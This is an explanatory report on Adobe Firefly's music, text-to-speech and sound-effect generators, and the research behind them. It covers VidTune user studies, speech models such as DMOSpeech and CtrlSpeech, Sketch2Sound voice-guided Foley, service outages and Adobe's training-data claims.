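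### What video creators find hard

Other research, much of it from Adobe, looks at how users describe the music they want and choose among the results. *It's more of a vibe I'm going for* (Hammad, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Adobe, found that video creators talked about music as "vibes" and rarely used musical terms. The researchers built a prototype called VibeClip that drafts a description of suitable music from a clip's images and transcript, which the creator can then edit or rewrite (Rible, 2025, *Designing for "Vibes"*). The suggestions helped people explore, while writing a prompt directly worked better for those who knew exactly what they wanted.

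Generate Music offers the same two routes, and its first tag is "vibe". Adobe has not said whether it developed the product from this study.

Huh, Fraser and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of choosing music in more depth in *VidTune*. Mina Huh, of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Adobe Research, where the other four authors are based. Adobe Research's *When the Music Fits* (2026) describes VidTune as experimental and not a current or announced Adobe product.

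The researchers began by watching eight experienced creators, three of them deaf or hard of hearing, make music for their own videos. The creators used Suno, a popular music generator, rather than Firefly. Those with musical training asked for particular instruments and tempos. The others described the video or the reaction they wanted from the audience, and some did not know what music would suit that audience. A 46-year-old creator worried that the music would sound outdated to students.

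Listening to the results took even more effort than writing prompts. The creators made an average of 15 tracks each and replayed them because they forgot which ones they had liked. Suno's tracks lasted two to four minutes, so people with short scenes had to search each track for a usable section. Some put exact timings in their prompts, but the music did not follow them. Generate Music's duration setting avoids the excess length. It also makes four variations at a time, which one participant had asked for after getting frustrated with two, but users still have to listen to each one.

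VidTune is designed to make the tracks easier to tell apart. It expands a prompt into six more specific ones, generates a track from each and shows the four that best fit the scene and the user's earlier choices. It also gives each track a picture based on the user's video. If the video shows a cartoon octopus, the picture might show the octopus playing the track's main instrument, with warm colours for cheerful music and blurred motion for a fast tempo. Users can also ask for changes in ordinary language, such as "make it more calm".

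The pictures worked better than the prompt expansion. In a separate test, 20 people heard a track and chose which of two pictures belonged to it. They chose correctly 88% of the time with VidTune's pictures and 70% with more generic ones, where guessing would give 50%. Expanding the prompts did not make the music significantly more varied overall, though it added some variety when the original prompt was short.

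Twelve creators then made music for short animated films with both VidTune and a simpler interface that used the same music model. On a seven-point scale, they rated VidTune's pictures higher for comparing tracks (5.0 against 3.0) and for remembering them (5.4 against 3.2). All 12 listened to every track in the simpler interface, while some skipped tracks that looked unsuitable in VidTune. The creators also made more tracks with VidTune, an average of 28 against 16. But the study found no significant difference in mental effort, frustration or satisfaction with the exploration. Several people wanted finer control, such as making only the piano louder.

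Eleven of the 12 used more than one track in a film, even though the films lasted only 45 to 60 seconds. VidTune and the simpler interface both let users score scenes separately, which may have encouraged this. Still, the result suggests that one track matched to a video's length and general mood, which is what Generate Music provides, will often be only part of a soundtrack.

In the last study, six creators used VidTune on their own videos, with no other interface for comparison. Four of them had taken part in the earlier studies, so the three studies involved 22 people. One creator, who is deaf, had previously chosen songs with lyrics because she could read the lyrics, and said that VidTune "lets us see the music". She still wanted more detailed information about a track before publishing it. Another creator, who appeared in her own videos, liked that the pictures included her purple hair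 but felt that some did not look like her.

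## How Generate Speech turns a script into a voiceover

A voiceover has to contain exactly the words in the script, so Generate Speech is built around a text editor. Most of its controls change how those words sound.

### From script to audio file

The user pastes in a script or imports it as a DOCX or TXT file. They choose a model (Firefly Speech or ElevenLabs), then a voice. With Firefly Speech they also choose a language and accent, such as English (US) or English (India), and can adjust speed and pitch. A short sample plays the voice with those settings. According to TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly just added three new AI audio tools for creators*, Firefly can also detect the script's language, and each voice is labeled by gender and age, such as "non-binary" or "senior".

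Suppose someone is making a safety-training video with the line "The engineers read the HAZOP report. Nobody slept." HAZOP is short for "hazard and operability study", and engineers pronounce it as a word. With Firefly Speech, the controls should affect the line like this:

| Control | What the user does | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Picks an older woman instead of a young man | The speaker |
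| Language and accent | Picks English (India) instead of English (US) | The accent throughout |
| Speed | Drags the slider right | Both sentences get faster |
| Pitch | Drags the slider left | Both sentences get deeper |
| Pause | Adds one second after "report" | A silence before "Nobody slept" |
| Tone | Marks "Nobody slept" as negative | The delivery of those two words |
| Pronunciation | Types "HAZ-op" for "HAZOP" and "red" for "read" | The sounds of those two words |

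A new pause lasts one second, but users can change it to any length from 0.25 to 3 seconds, according to Adobe's *Add pauses to the speech text*. Adobe's *Add tone to the speech text* lists four categories of tone: neutral, positive, negative and expressive. A coloured label in the script marks each passage that has a tone.

To correct a word's pronunciation, the user highlights the word and types it as it should sound. Adobe's *Fix pronunciation in the speech text* gives the example "uhn-fer-GET-uh-buhl" for "unforgettable". The user can apply the correction to one instance or every instance in the script.

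Speed and pitch apply to the voice as a whole, so users cannot raise the pitch of a single word, though tone is the closest substitute. Adobe also advertises control over emphasis, but its instructions describe no separate setting for it. Adobe's *Generate text-to-speech audio for any project* suggests adding commas where the voice should pause, and ending a line with a question mark or exclamation mark to make it sound curious or excited.

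Users can preview selected text before generating the full voiceover. TechRadar's reviewer had to select the whole passage to hear it and wanted a simple play button. Users then click Generate and download the audio, which is a WAV file for the ElevenLabs model, according to Adobe's *Generate realistic AI voiceovers with ElevenLabs in Firefly*.

### How text becomes speech

Adobe has not explained how Firefly Speech works, but its researchers have published related work. Zeyu Jin and Rithesh Kumar helped develop the Firefly Voice Model, which powers Firefly's tools for translating recordings, according to Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025). They co-wrote two papers on speech generation with university researchers, *DMOSpeech* (Li, Kumar and Jin, 2024) and *SpeechOp* (Lovelace, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Both papers use latent diffusion, which Adobe's researchers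 also used for music and sound effects. Neither paper says its model is in Firefly.

*CtrlSpeech* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the University of Texas at Austin and Amazon. It also uses diffusion but generates speech a fraction of a second at a time, and it is easier to follow because users can control several of its stages separately. The three systems differ in detail, but all have to do four things.

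**Text to sounds.** English spelling doesn't reliably indicate pronunciation, so many systems first convert the script into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. DMOSpeech uses a ready-made program for this. SpeechOp instead uses a text encoder that processes individual characters, which Lovelace and colleagues chose because it captures phonetic information.

**Timing and melody.** The model needs a length for each sound and a pitch that rises and falls. DMOSpeech fixes only the total length in advance, from the number of phonemes in the script and the speaking rate in a sample of the chosen voice. At 0.08 seconds per phoneme, a script of 50 phonemes gets 4 seconds. The network then fits the sounds into that time as it removes the noise. CtrlSpeech can work from the text alone or take a duration, pitch and loudness for every phoneme.

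For pitch, CtrlSpeech uses the mel scale, which is closer to human hearing than frequency in hertz:

m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency of the voice and m is its position on the scale. A voice at 120 Hz has a value of about 178, and doubling the frequency to 240 Hz raises the value only to about 332. CtrlSpeech divides the range from 65 to 650 Hz into 126 equal steps on this scale, so each step covers fewer hertz for deep voices, where people hear small differences better.

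**The speaker's voice.** CtrlSpeech gets the voice from a short recording and from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the person sounds. Zheng and colleagues scored how closely the output matched the real speaker, and genuine recordings scored 0.73. The model scored 0.07 with no information about the speaker, 0.48 with the embedding, 0.53 with the recording and 0.63 with both. A menu of voices like Firefly's could work by storing this information for each voice.

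CtrlSpeech generates 40 latents for each second of audio, in groups of four, so each group covers a tenth of a second. One network works through the groups in order and keeps track of what came before, while a smaller diffusion network fills in each group. DMOSpeech instead removes noise from the whole clip at once. In both systems, a decoder then turns the latents into a waveform.

Distillation can also speed up speech models. Li and colleagues used it to cut the number of steps from 128 to 4. At the speeds they measured on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, ten seconds of speech would take 0.7 seconds to generate, down from 9.6 seconds.

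### Why words come out wrong

Many mispronunciations begin when Generate Speech converts text to sounds. Adobe warns about proper names, technical terms and words with more than one pronunciation. "The engineers read the HAZOP report" has two of these problems. "Read" could be present or past tense, and the only clue is the past-tense "slept" in the next sentence. "HAZOP" could be said as a word or spelled out letter by letter.

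Correcting the spelling does not always help. In *Correcting pronunciation*, a post on Adobe's community forum, BernardJTB (2026) described entering "haz-op" for this word. It sounded right in the preview, but the generated audio had "haz-O-P". This is a single report without a reply, so the cause is unknown, but it is a good reason to follow Adobe's advice to generate a new version after a correction and play all of it.

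In principle, a model could replace just the faulty word. For many of SpeechOp's training examples, Lovelace and colleagues added noise only to the middle of a recording, so the model learned to fill a gap between two stretches of clean speech. Adobe's instructions for Generate Speech do not describe a way to replace a single word.

Other errors arise later, when the model produces the sound. TechRadar's reviewer heard "lan" for "land", a common word with only one pronunciation, so the generator probably dropped the last consonant. Faulty training data can cause similar problems. The original version of DMOSpeech cut off the ends of sentences in about 10% of its output because the software that divided up its training recordings had also cut off sentence endings.

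Researchers usually measure such errors by running the speech through a transcription program and counting the words that don't match the script. The original DMOSpeech had an error rate of 9.51%. The faster version, which Li and colleagues also trained to be easy to transcribe, had a rate of 1.94%, slightly below the 2.19% for real recordings. Transcription programs also make mistakes, so the lower rate doesn't mean the faster version is clearer than a person. A program might also miss a mispronunciation by using the context to transcribe "lan" as "land".

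### Why the delivery can sound flat

A script gives the words but little indication of how to deliver them. "Nobody slept" could be a joke or a confession, and a model given only the text has to produce one reading, which may well be a safe one.

To measure how much of a speaker's delivery can't be determined from the text, Zheng and colleagues generated sentences that a real speaker had recorded and compared the pitch of the two versions from moment to moment. From text alone, their larger model had a typical error of about 68 Hz. When they supplied the pitch, loudness and duration of each phoneme, the error fell to 38 Hz. They conclude that precise melody is hard to recover from text. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a reading can differ from the recording and still be good. An older system, DrawSpeech, had an error of 44 Hz from text alone, so part of the gap is specific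 to their model.

Making a model faster can narrow its delivery further. Li and colleagues had DMOSpeech read the same text in the same voice 50 times, and repeated this for 40 voices. Pitch varied about 17% less in the fast version than in the original, and in the examples they plotted, it clustered around the average pitch of the voice sample. They call this "mode shrinkage". Listeners rated the fast version about as natural as the original (4.27 against 4.22 out of 5). The loss of variety was much smaller when the text changed, so the drawback is for people who click Generate again hoping for a different performance.

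If Firefly Speech has similar limits, its tone and pause controls are a sensible remedy because they supply information missing from the script. They are still coarse, since a tone label covers a whole word or phrase, while CtrlSpeech accepts a separate pitch for each sound.

### Firefly Speech and ElevenLabs compared

The two models have quite different controls, so switching between them takes more than changing one menu setting. This comparison uses Multilingual v2, the ElevenLabs model available at the August launch.

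| | Firefly Speech | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 8 | 29 |
| English accents | US, India | US, UK, Australia, Canada |
| Speed | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch | Yes | Not listed |
| Pauses, tone and pronunciation tools | Yes | Not listed |
| Other voice settings | None listed | Stability, similarity, style exaggeration, speaker boost |

The ElevenLabs settings mostly affect the voice as a whole. Stability makes it more consistent, similarity keeps it closer to the original voice, and style exaggeration strengthens its manner of speaking. The speaker boost switch increases the likeness further. Adobe lists no tools for marking a pause or correcting a word with this model. Users would have to respell a mispronounced word such as "HAZOP" in the script, perhaps with Find & Replace, and rely on punctuation for pauses.

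Adobe recommends the ElevenLabs model for "emotional range and contextual understanding", and Firefly Speech for high-quality, natural-sounding voices. ElevenLabs may interpret a script better on its own, while Firefly Speech seems easier to correct by hand. The choice of model also affects users' rights in the recording.

Adobe advertises "over 20 languages" for the tool as a whole, but Firefly Speech supports only eight. Adobe said in August 2026 that Firefly Speech has 12 combinations of language and accent: three Spanish (Spain, Argentina and Latin America), two English, two French (France and Canada), and one each for Dutch, German, Hindi, Italian and Mandarin. ElevenLabs covers those eight languages and 21 more, including Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian.

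A model that supports more languages does not always offer more accents. Firefly Speech has Indian English and Argentinian Spanish, which Adobe does not list for ElevenLabs, but it has no British English. Two Adobe community managers confirmed this in April 2026 after GilbyR (2026) complained in *No English (British) accent option in Adobe Firefly*. Another user replied that the missing accent made the product "unusable for us in the UK". The ElevenLabs model does have a British accent, but neither manager mentioned it.

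Some customers may be unable to use the ElevenLabs model. In *Error generating speech*, maxit Česká republika (2025) reported getting an error message on a company account until they enabled third-party models in its administrator settings. In *Trying to generate speech using the ElevenLabs model* (WPLoughlin, 2026), a forum expert, rather than Adobe, said that state AI laws restrict the model's use in some places, including Texas and Illinois.

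### How many voices there are

Published counts range from 45 to more than 70, mainly because some cover one model and others cover both.

| Count | When | Source | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | October 2025 | The Verge | Both models |
| Over 70 | October 2025 | Slator | Both models |
| Over 60 | Undated | Adobe | Both models |
| 45 | August 2026 | TechRadar | Firefly Speech |

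The two launch reports, *Adobe’s new AI audio tools can add soundtracks and voice-overs to videos* and Slator's *Adobe Firefly Launches New Feature for Multilingual AI Voiceovers*, counted Adobe's and its partners' voices together. Adobe's figure of over 60 must also include ElevenLabs voices, since it covers more than 20 languages. "More than 50", "over 60" and "over 70" could all describe the same total, although it would be odd for Adobe to choose a lower figure later.

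TechRadar's reviewer did not say which model had 45 voices, but it was probably Adobe's own Firefly Speech. The reviewer adjusted the pauses and found the tone and pronunciation tools in a menu, and Adobe lists all three features only for Firefly Speech. If the 45 voices were Adobe's and the total was still above 70, ElevenLabs supplied at least 26.

### Whether users can clone a voice

Generate Speech has no documented way to clone a voice. In Adobe's instructions for both models, users pick a voice from a list, and there is no step for uploading a recording. The "similarity" setting for ElevenLabs refers to the chosen voice.

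Firefly's tools for translating audio and video clone the original speaker's voice in the new language. Adobe Research says it built in safeguards against deepfakes, including a way to detect when someone has added a new voice to a video. It has not said whether the Firefly Voice Model behind the translation tools is related to Firefly Speech.

The limit in Generate Speech is probably a product decision, since Adobe's researchers can already clone voices well. DMOSpeech copies a voice from a short sample. Listeners rated its output closer to the sample than a different real recording of the same person (4.35 against 3.51 on a five-point scale). Li and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of deepfakes and call for watermarks and better ways to detect synthetic speech.

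### When the service fails

Generate Speech runs in a browser and depends on Adobe's servers, so users cannot use it when the service is down. In January 2026, while the tool was still in beta, many users lost access for about six days. They reported the problem in a thread on Adobe's forum, *P:The firefly Text to speech/ Avatar and is not loading* (2026), which drew 125 replies.

On 8 January, users began reporting that the list of voices was empty and the Generate button was greyed out. Changing browsers or computers did not help, and one user bought more credits to no effect. Switching models did not help either, because the ElevenLabs voices had also disappeared. The fault also affected Firefly's talking avatars. A forum expert who relayed updates from Adobe but did not work there said that not everyone was affected.

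Some users also could not open voiceovers they had already made, so those who had not downloaded them lost access to finished work. Several had deadlines, and one cancelled their subscription. Others replied that nobody should rely on beta software for paid work. The user who cancelled answered that a beta tool might mispronounce words, but that it was unacceptable at the price for it to disappear for days without warning.

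The forum expert said the problem had been fixed on 14 January but gave no cause. In most later replies, users confirmed that the voices were back, and one user's old recordings had reappeared, but a few people still got errors. One of them traced a separate fault to hidden characters in imported text files, which stopped Firefly from converting the script until the user removed them.

A smaller failure followed in April. spbitter (2026) reported in *Adobe Firefly Speech is Talking Like Its Jaw is Broken* that every voice had started to slur its words, so that "English" came out as "Anglish". Another user had the same problem on the day of a deadline. Three days later the voices sounded normal again, though spbitter had found nothing to fix.

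## How Generate Sound Effects follows a text prompt and a voice

Film studios often make sound effects through Foley, in which an artist performs footsteps, knocks and rustling clothes with props, in time with the picture. A text-to-sound model can quickly supply an explosion, but Flores García and colleagues point out in the Sketch2Sound paper that the sound designer must then painstakingly adjust its timing to fit the scene.

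Users of Generate Sound Effects can type a prompt and position the resulting sound by hand, or they can type a prompt and perform the sound with their voice to set its timing and loudness.

### Working from text alone

The user describes a sound, plays the variations that Firefly generates, and picks one. Firefly places it on a timeline at the playhead, which marks the current position. The user can then drag it, trim it, change its volume, or swap it for another variation.

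To build a scene, the user generates each sound separately. Adobe demonstrates this with a video of a rainforest stream, using the prompt "a relaxing stream babbling sound" for one track and "Birds chirping in the deep forest" for another. The user can then make the birds quieter without changing the sound of the water.

A single prompt for both sounds would put them in one clip. *SoundStager* (Yoo, Hernandez Santisteban and colleagues, 2026), an Adobe paper on designing whole soundscapes, identifies this lack of control over individual sounds as a problem with text-to-sound tools. It adds that creators often struggle to describe sounds in words.

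Adobe's researchers have tried to make text prompts more effective. In *GenAI for Sound Design*, Nieto (2025) presented SILA, a method that measures properties such as loudness, brightness and reverb in the training recordings and adds them to the recordings' descriptions. The description of a thunderclap might gain "loudness: very loud" and "reverb: very wet". A model trained on these descriptions can respond to the same phrases in a prompt, with no extra computation. It is unclear whether Firefly's model was trained this way. In the same talk, Nieto called text prompts "quite limiting" even with SILA, and presented voice control as the next step.

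### Roaring in time with a lion

Adobe's example for the voice feature starts with a silent, AI-generated video of a lion roaring. To add the roar, the user follows these steps:

1. Open "Voice to sound effects", upload the video and move the playhead to the point where the sound should go.
2. Start recording and, after a three-second countdown, roar in time with the lion.
3. Play the recording back to check it.
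4. Type "lion roaring" and click Generate.
5. Listen to the variations and choose one for the timeline.

The prompt determines what the sound is, and the user's voice recording determines its timing and loudness. If the prompt describes a lion's roar and the user starts with a low growl and is loudest two seconds in, the roar should do the same. With the same recording and the prompt "motorcycle revving", the result should in principle be an engine that is loudest at the same moment.

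Users can also upload an audio file instead of recording live, and the sound may not have to be a voice. According to DevX, Justin Salamon of Adobe said that users of Project Super Sonic, the tool's experimental predecessor, could clap their hands or play an instrument. So tapping on a desk might guide footsteps better than saying "tap, tap, tap".

The tool has several limits:

| Feature | Limit |
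|---|---|
| Uploaded video or audio | 30 seconds, as MP4, MOV, MP3, WAV or AAC |
| Voice recording | 30 seconds, or the length of the video if that is shorter |
| Timeline | Five audio tracks in addition to the uploaded file |
| Output | Sound effects and ambient noise, but no music, speech or sung lyrics |

The 30-second limit makes the tool suitable for single shots and short social media clips. A user would have to divide a five-minute film, the longest that Generate Music can score with one track, into at least ten pieces. The tool also does not generate speech, even when the user records spoken words.

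When Adobe launched the beta in July 2025, a reporter watched an employee use the voice feature to make two sounds. According to Engadget's *Adobe Firefly can now generate sound effects from your audio cues*, a "zzzztttt" produced a faithful zipper sound at the intended volume, but footsteps on concrete were less convincing. Two sounds from a company's own demonstration are limited evidence. Sketch2Sound, the closest published method, had a much larger test.

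### Whether Firefly uses Sketch2Sound

Sketch2Sound, by researchers at Adobe and Northwestern University, takes the same two inputs as the Firefly feature. Salamon and his colleague Oriol Nieto worked on both.

Adobe's own accounts don't explicitly link Generate Sound Effects to the Sketch2Sound paper. Adobe Research calls voice performance the most innovative part of the tool but does not name the paper, and Adobe's catalogue entry for the paper does not mention Firefly.

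The Northwestern side is more direct. On 1 September 2025, Hugo Flores García, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues announced on their project page that Firefly had incorporated Sketch2Sound as the Generate Sound Effects beta. He also said in Northwestern University's *AI and the Art of Sound* that Adobe had patented the method and released it in Firefly. He was about to join Adobe's sound design research group, so he was well placed to know.

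The tool was almost certainly developed from Sketch2Sound, but Adobe may have changed it considerably. The published model follows the loudness, brightness and pitch of a recording. Adobe says that Firefly uses the recording only for "timing and energy", which would require loudness alone. Roaring at a higher pitch may therefore not make the generated lion sound smaller.

### How Sketch2Sound follows a voice

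Sketch2Sound first reduces the imitation to three curves, each with one entry for every 25 milliseconds of sound:

- **Loudness** is the strength of the sound, weighted for the ear's different sensitivity to low and high frequencies.
- **Brightness** is the spectral centroid, the average of the frequencies present, weighted by their strength. A hiss has a high centroid and a rumble a low one.
- **Pitch** comes from a ready-made pitch detector, which gives a probability for each possible note. The researchers set probabilities below 0.1 to zero, because they could carry traces of the voice's own character into the result.

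The formula for the centroid is

centroid = Σ f·A(f) / Σ A(f)

where A(f) is the strength of the sound at frequency f. A frame with equally strong components at 200 Hz and 1,000 Hz has a centroid of 600 Hz.

The curves run at the same rate as the model's latents, so each entry lines up with one latent vector, and the model can combine them by simple addition:

z_ctrl = p(c_ctrl) + z

Here z is the noisy latents, c_ctrl is a control curve and p is a linear layer, which multiplies the curve by weights learned in training. If the loudness in one frame is 0.5 and the weight for one number in the latents is 0.6, the layer adds 0.3 to that number. A three-second roar has 120 frames, and each gets its own adjustment.

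One such layer per control is enough because each value in a curve describes only one moment. ControlNet, an earlier approach, requires a trainable copy of the network's whole encoder.

The researchers took a finished text-to-sound model and trained it for another 40,000 steps with the new layers. They calculated the three curves from ordinary sound recordings, so they did not need recordings of people imitating things. They then trained the model to remove noise from those recordings with the curves as extra information. The model learned to use the curves because they made the noise easier to remove. Nothing in the training directly penalised a mismatch in loudness or pitch.

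During this training, the researchers also blanked out each curve 20% of the time, and all of them together another 20% of the time. This lets a user leave out a control that doesn't suit the sound, such as pitch for a gust of wind.

### Why the imitation has to be blurred

The model trains on curves calculated from real recordings, so the curve for a lion's roar fits that roar exactly. When a person imitates the roar, the curve also contains small fluctuations from the human voice, and a model that follows all of them will make something that sounds partly human.

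Sketch2Sound removes this detail with a median filter, which replaces each value in a curve with the middle value of those around it. Take these loudness values, with a brief spike followed by a sustained sound:

1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7

With a window of three values, the filter turns them into

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7

The spike is gone, but the sustained sound still starts at exactly the same place. A moving average over the same window would have left a smaller bump where the spike was and turned the sudden start into a ramp. This is probably one reason the median filter did better in the tests than a low-pass filter, which acts more like a moving average.

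During training, the researchers randomly varied the window from 1 to 25 frames (up to 625 milliseconds). This lets users of the research model choose how literally it follows a performance, using a small window for a skilful imitation and a large one for a sound that nobody can imitate precisely. Adobe's instructions for Firefly don't mention such a setting.

### What the tests found

To test the method, Flores García and colleagues used VimSketch, a collection of about 12,000 vocal imitations with descriptions of the imitated sounds. They generated 10,000 sounds of up to five seconds with each version of the model, using a default filter window of 10 frames. They compared the loudness, brightness and pitch of each result with those of the imitation.

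| Version | CLAP score (higher is better) | Loudness error | Brightness error | Pitch error | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.273 | 13.41 dB | 10.34 semitones | 13.91 semitones | 2.57 |
| Loudness | 0.230 | 3.88 dB | 10.37 semitones | 12.45 semitones | 2.69 |
| Loudness and brightness | 0.219 | 3.60 dB | 4.39 semitones | 11.17 semitones | 2.67 |
| All three controls | 0.211 | 3.60 dB | 4.43 semitones | 1.49 semitones | 2.51 |
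| All three, low-pass filter | 0.166 | 2.19 dB | 3.33 semitones | 0.44 semitones | 3.30 |
| All three, no filter | 0.152 | 1.87 dB | 3.21 semitones | 0.45 semitones | 3.53 |

The controls clearly bring the result closer to the imitation in both pitch and loudness. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano, so the pitch error fell from more than an octave to about one and a half keys. The loudness error fell from 13.41 to 3.60 decibels, or from a factor of about 4.7 in amplitude to about 1.5. The text-only model had no access to the imitation, so its errors indicate how far apart the two sounds would be by chance. The pitch figures cover only moments when both the imitation and the result had a clear pitch, which leaves out much of a roar or a crash.

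With these controls, the output matched the text prompt less closely. The CLAP score, which measures that match, fell from 0.273 to 0.211, and about 70% of the drop came from adding loudness alone. Adobe promises that Firefly will follow the voice's timing and loudness, so most of the drop would remain even if Firefly left out pitch and brightness.

Without a filter, the model followed the voice even more closely, but the sounds were worse. FAD, which measures how far a set of sounds is from real ones, rose from 2.51 to 3.53, and the CLAP score fell to 0.152. The researchers described the sounds as "speechlike" rather than like what the prompt described.

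That description is the researchers' own impression. All the measurements in the table are automatic, and the paper reports no listening test, so it does not show whether people would find the lion convincing or the timing right. The researchers wrote that the controls reduced quality by a nearly negligible amount in most cases, and that better imitations produced better sounds.

The filter may also help explain the weak footsteps in Adobe's 2025 demonstration. A window of 10 frames covers 250 milliseconds, and a median filter removes any burst that fills less than half its window. The filter could therefore remove a footstep shorter than about 125 milliseconds from the loudness curve but keep a long zip. This is speculative, since Adobe has not published Firefly's filter settings.

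A loudness curve can change what the model puts in a scene. Given the prompt "forest ambience" and a recording with sudden bursts, Sketch2Sound placed birdsong on the bursts, although the prompt didn't mention birds. In recordings of forests, a sudden loud sound is often a bird. Similarly, given a prompt for bass and snare drums, it put the bass drum on the pitched parts of the voice and the snare on the unpitched parts.

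The model also tends to add background noise to the result, because the brightness curve still contains the room's hum or hiss when the performer is silent. The researchers suggest switching off the controls during quiet passages, but warn that this may fail in a noisy room. If Firefly uses brightness at all, recording in a quiet place should help.

### Faster generation and sound from video

Unlike a Foley artist, who hears each sound while making it, a Firefly user records first and then waits for the result. *FlashFoley*, an open-source extension of Sketch2Sound, nearly removes the wait. It uses the same three controls with a faster generator, which makes 11 seconds of sound in 75 milliseconds. It can also generate sound in chunks during the performance, so a person could adjust their voice in response to what they hear.

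Some controllable models are slower. Desbos, Bahram and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Oriented Framework for Evaluation of SFX Generation*, compared five published systems that make variations of an existing sound. Game designers need these variations because players notice repetition. One of the systems was T-Foley, whose method for following a loudness curve was a basis for Sketch2Sound. It produced about 139 variations an hour, or one every 26 seconds. ThinkSound, which makes targeted edits, produced about 6,061 an hour, though on different hardware.

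Speed was one of nine requirements in that comparison, and no system was best at everything. AudioX, which made 400 variations an hour, had the best balance between resembling the original and varying from it. Desbos and colleagues did not test Firefly or Sketch2Sound.

Other researchers want to take the timing from the video instead of from a performance. Adobe has its own research system for this, MultiFoley, which accepts video, text and audio together. Nieto presented it in April 2025, before the Firefly beta launched, explaining that synchronising sound with video by hand can be tedious. Users of the released tool still have to do that work, so the match with the video depends on where they put the playhead and how well they perform.

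Two recent systems show progress in generating sound for video. Flowley, the model in *Precise Video-to-Audio Generation with Cross-Modal Alignment in Latent Space* (2026), uses detailed captions of the sounds a silent video should have, including off-screen sounds. It outperformed earlier systems on a range of automatic measures. *FoleyDesigner* (2026) tracks objects as they move across the picture and places their sounds to match in stereo, while Sketch2Sound makes only mono audio.

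Automatic timing would suit someone who needs fifty ordinary footsteps. It is less clearly an improvement for the lion's roar, because the video doesn't determine whether the roar should sound frightening or tired, and a performer can at least suggest that with their voice.

### Changing a sound without starting again

Sound designers rarely keep the first version of an effect. They may want a heavier punch or a more muffled bark, but rewriting the prompt and generating again can lose the timing and character they liked. Users can trim an effect and adjust its volume in Firefly's timeline, but Firefly's instructions don't mention a way to revise it by describing the change they want.

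*FoleyForge* (Morais, Flores García et al., 2026) addresses this with a new version of Sketch2Sound that edits an existing sound. The user supplies the sound and an instruction such as "make it metallic". The model starts from a mixture of about nine parts noise to one part original, and it can also use a clean copy of the original throughout. The original's loudness curve helps preserve the timing.

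No suitable public collection of edited sound effects existed, so the researchers built one with 464,000 examples. Some used ordinary studio operations, such as adding reverb. For others, Sketch2Sound generated matching pairs, such as a metal door and a wooden one, from the same loudness curve or the same starting noise. Other examples had an instruction to change nothing.

This evaluation did include a listening test, in which 25 participants rated edits of ten sounds from 1 to 5. The comparison also included SAO-Instruct, an existing editor that follows instructions, and SDEdit, which adds noise to a sound and regenerates it.

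| Version | Followed the instruction | Audio quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original, passed off as an edit | 1.76 | 4.54 |
| SAO-Instruct | 2.69 | 3.73 |
| SDEdit | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| FoleyForge | 3.22 | 3.43 |

FoleyForge followed instructions best, by statistically significant margins, but its audio quality was lower than SAO-Instruct's. A score of 3.22 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The original sounds came from Sketch2Sound, which probably gave FoleyForge an advantage because it had trained on similar material.

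On a separate set of subtler edits, two AI judges disagreed on whether FoleyForge or SAO-Instruct was better, and licensing restrictions prevented a listening test. Neither part of the study tested whether a sound followed a person's voice, so the study does not fill the gap left by the Sketch2Sound paper.

Adobe previewed a related idea, Project Sound Bender, at its MAX conference on 11 November 2026. *Adobe MAX 2026 Sneaks* (Yang, 2026) describes a tool that extracts a sound the user names from a finished mix. The user can then explore variations on an interactive canvas, shape the sound in real time or match its movement to a video. The user can also start from a description alone. For the lion, a user could pull a roar out of an old soundtrack and reshape it to fit a new shot, which Generate Sound Effects has no documented way to do.

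On Cue, another project at the same event, uses a timing signal to determine when something happens in a generated video. The user draws the signal or takes it from a piece of music. They could therefore start with the sound and make the picture follow it, which reverses the usual order.

Sound Bender is a research preview, and Adobe has not announced a release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Adobe MAX Sneaks*. Adobe says that about half of the projects it previews each year end up in its software, according to Stout in *Adobe MAX 2026 Sneaks*. The public could try two of the ten projects immediately on a new Adobe website, and Stout expected Sound Bender to be among the next.

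## What the models were trained on

Adobe says it had the right to use everything it trained its audio models on. It has not named any record label, music library, sound-effects collection or speaker that supplied the material.

### What Adobe says about each model

The most specific statement comes from Alexandru Costin, the Adobe vice president who introduced the music and speech betas. "We purchased music and voice from IP owners," Costin said in October 2025, according to The Verge, explaining why Adobe was confident in calling the results commercially safe. Costin also told reporters that Adobe had trained the soundtrack model "like we trained the other Adobe Firefly models", The Letter Two reported.

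Adobe's product pages, which are undated, give a line or two for each tool:

- **Music.** Adobe defines an AI music generator as a tool that uses "machine learning models trained on licensed audio". This is a general definition, though Adobe presumably means it to cover Firefly.
- **Speech.** In Adobe's *AI voice generator*, the company says it trained the Firefly Speech Model on "licensed and public domain content".
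- **Sound effects.** Adobe's *Create unique soundscapes with the AI sound effect generator* has the strongest wording, "trained only on licensed and public domain data".

Adobe also argues on the sound-effects page that every output is "commercially safe" because the training data is licensed or in the public domain. Its launch post of August 2026 repeats the phrase without mentioning training data.

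Adobe says it trains Firefly models in general on licensed content, such as that from its own marketplace Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired. Adobe Stock is the only source it names, and only as an example, so it is unclear whether any of the audio models used it. Adobe says it does not mine the web or video-hosting sites. It also says it has never trained Firefly on users' content, and a community manager said the same about voice recordings in November 2025, in reply to a question from anoopvijayan (2025), in *Firefly Generative Speech Beta be used my data to train or improve*.

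### What "licensed" and "public domain" can cover

"Licensed" training data can include work by artists who made no individual deal with Adobe. In its training summary for Firefly Image Model 5, Adobe lists OpenImages v7, a large public collection of permissively licensed pictures, and free-to-use images from the photo site Flickr. The photographers had offered these images to everyone on standard terms. People share music and sound effects in the same way, so Adobe could have used such material for its audio models too.

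The public domain probably contributed little to the music model. Recorded music usually has separate copyrights for the composition and the recording, so a pianist's recent recording of a Beethoven sonata is protected even though the sonata is in the public domain. In the United States, copyright has expired only on recordings published before 1926, and their crackle and narrow frequency range make them poor examples of "studio-quality" sound. Some modern recordings are free to use because their makers gave up their rights, but most of the training music was probably licensed.

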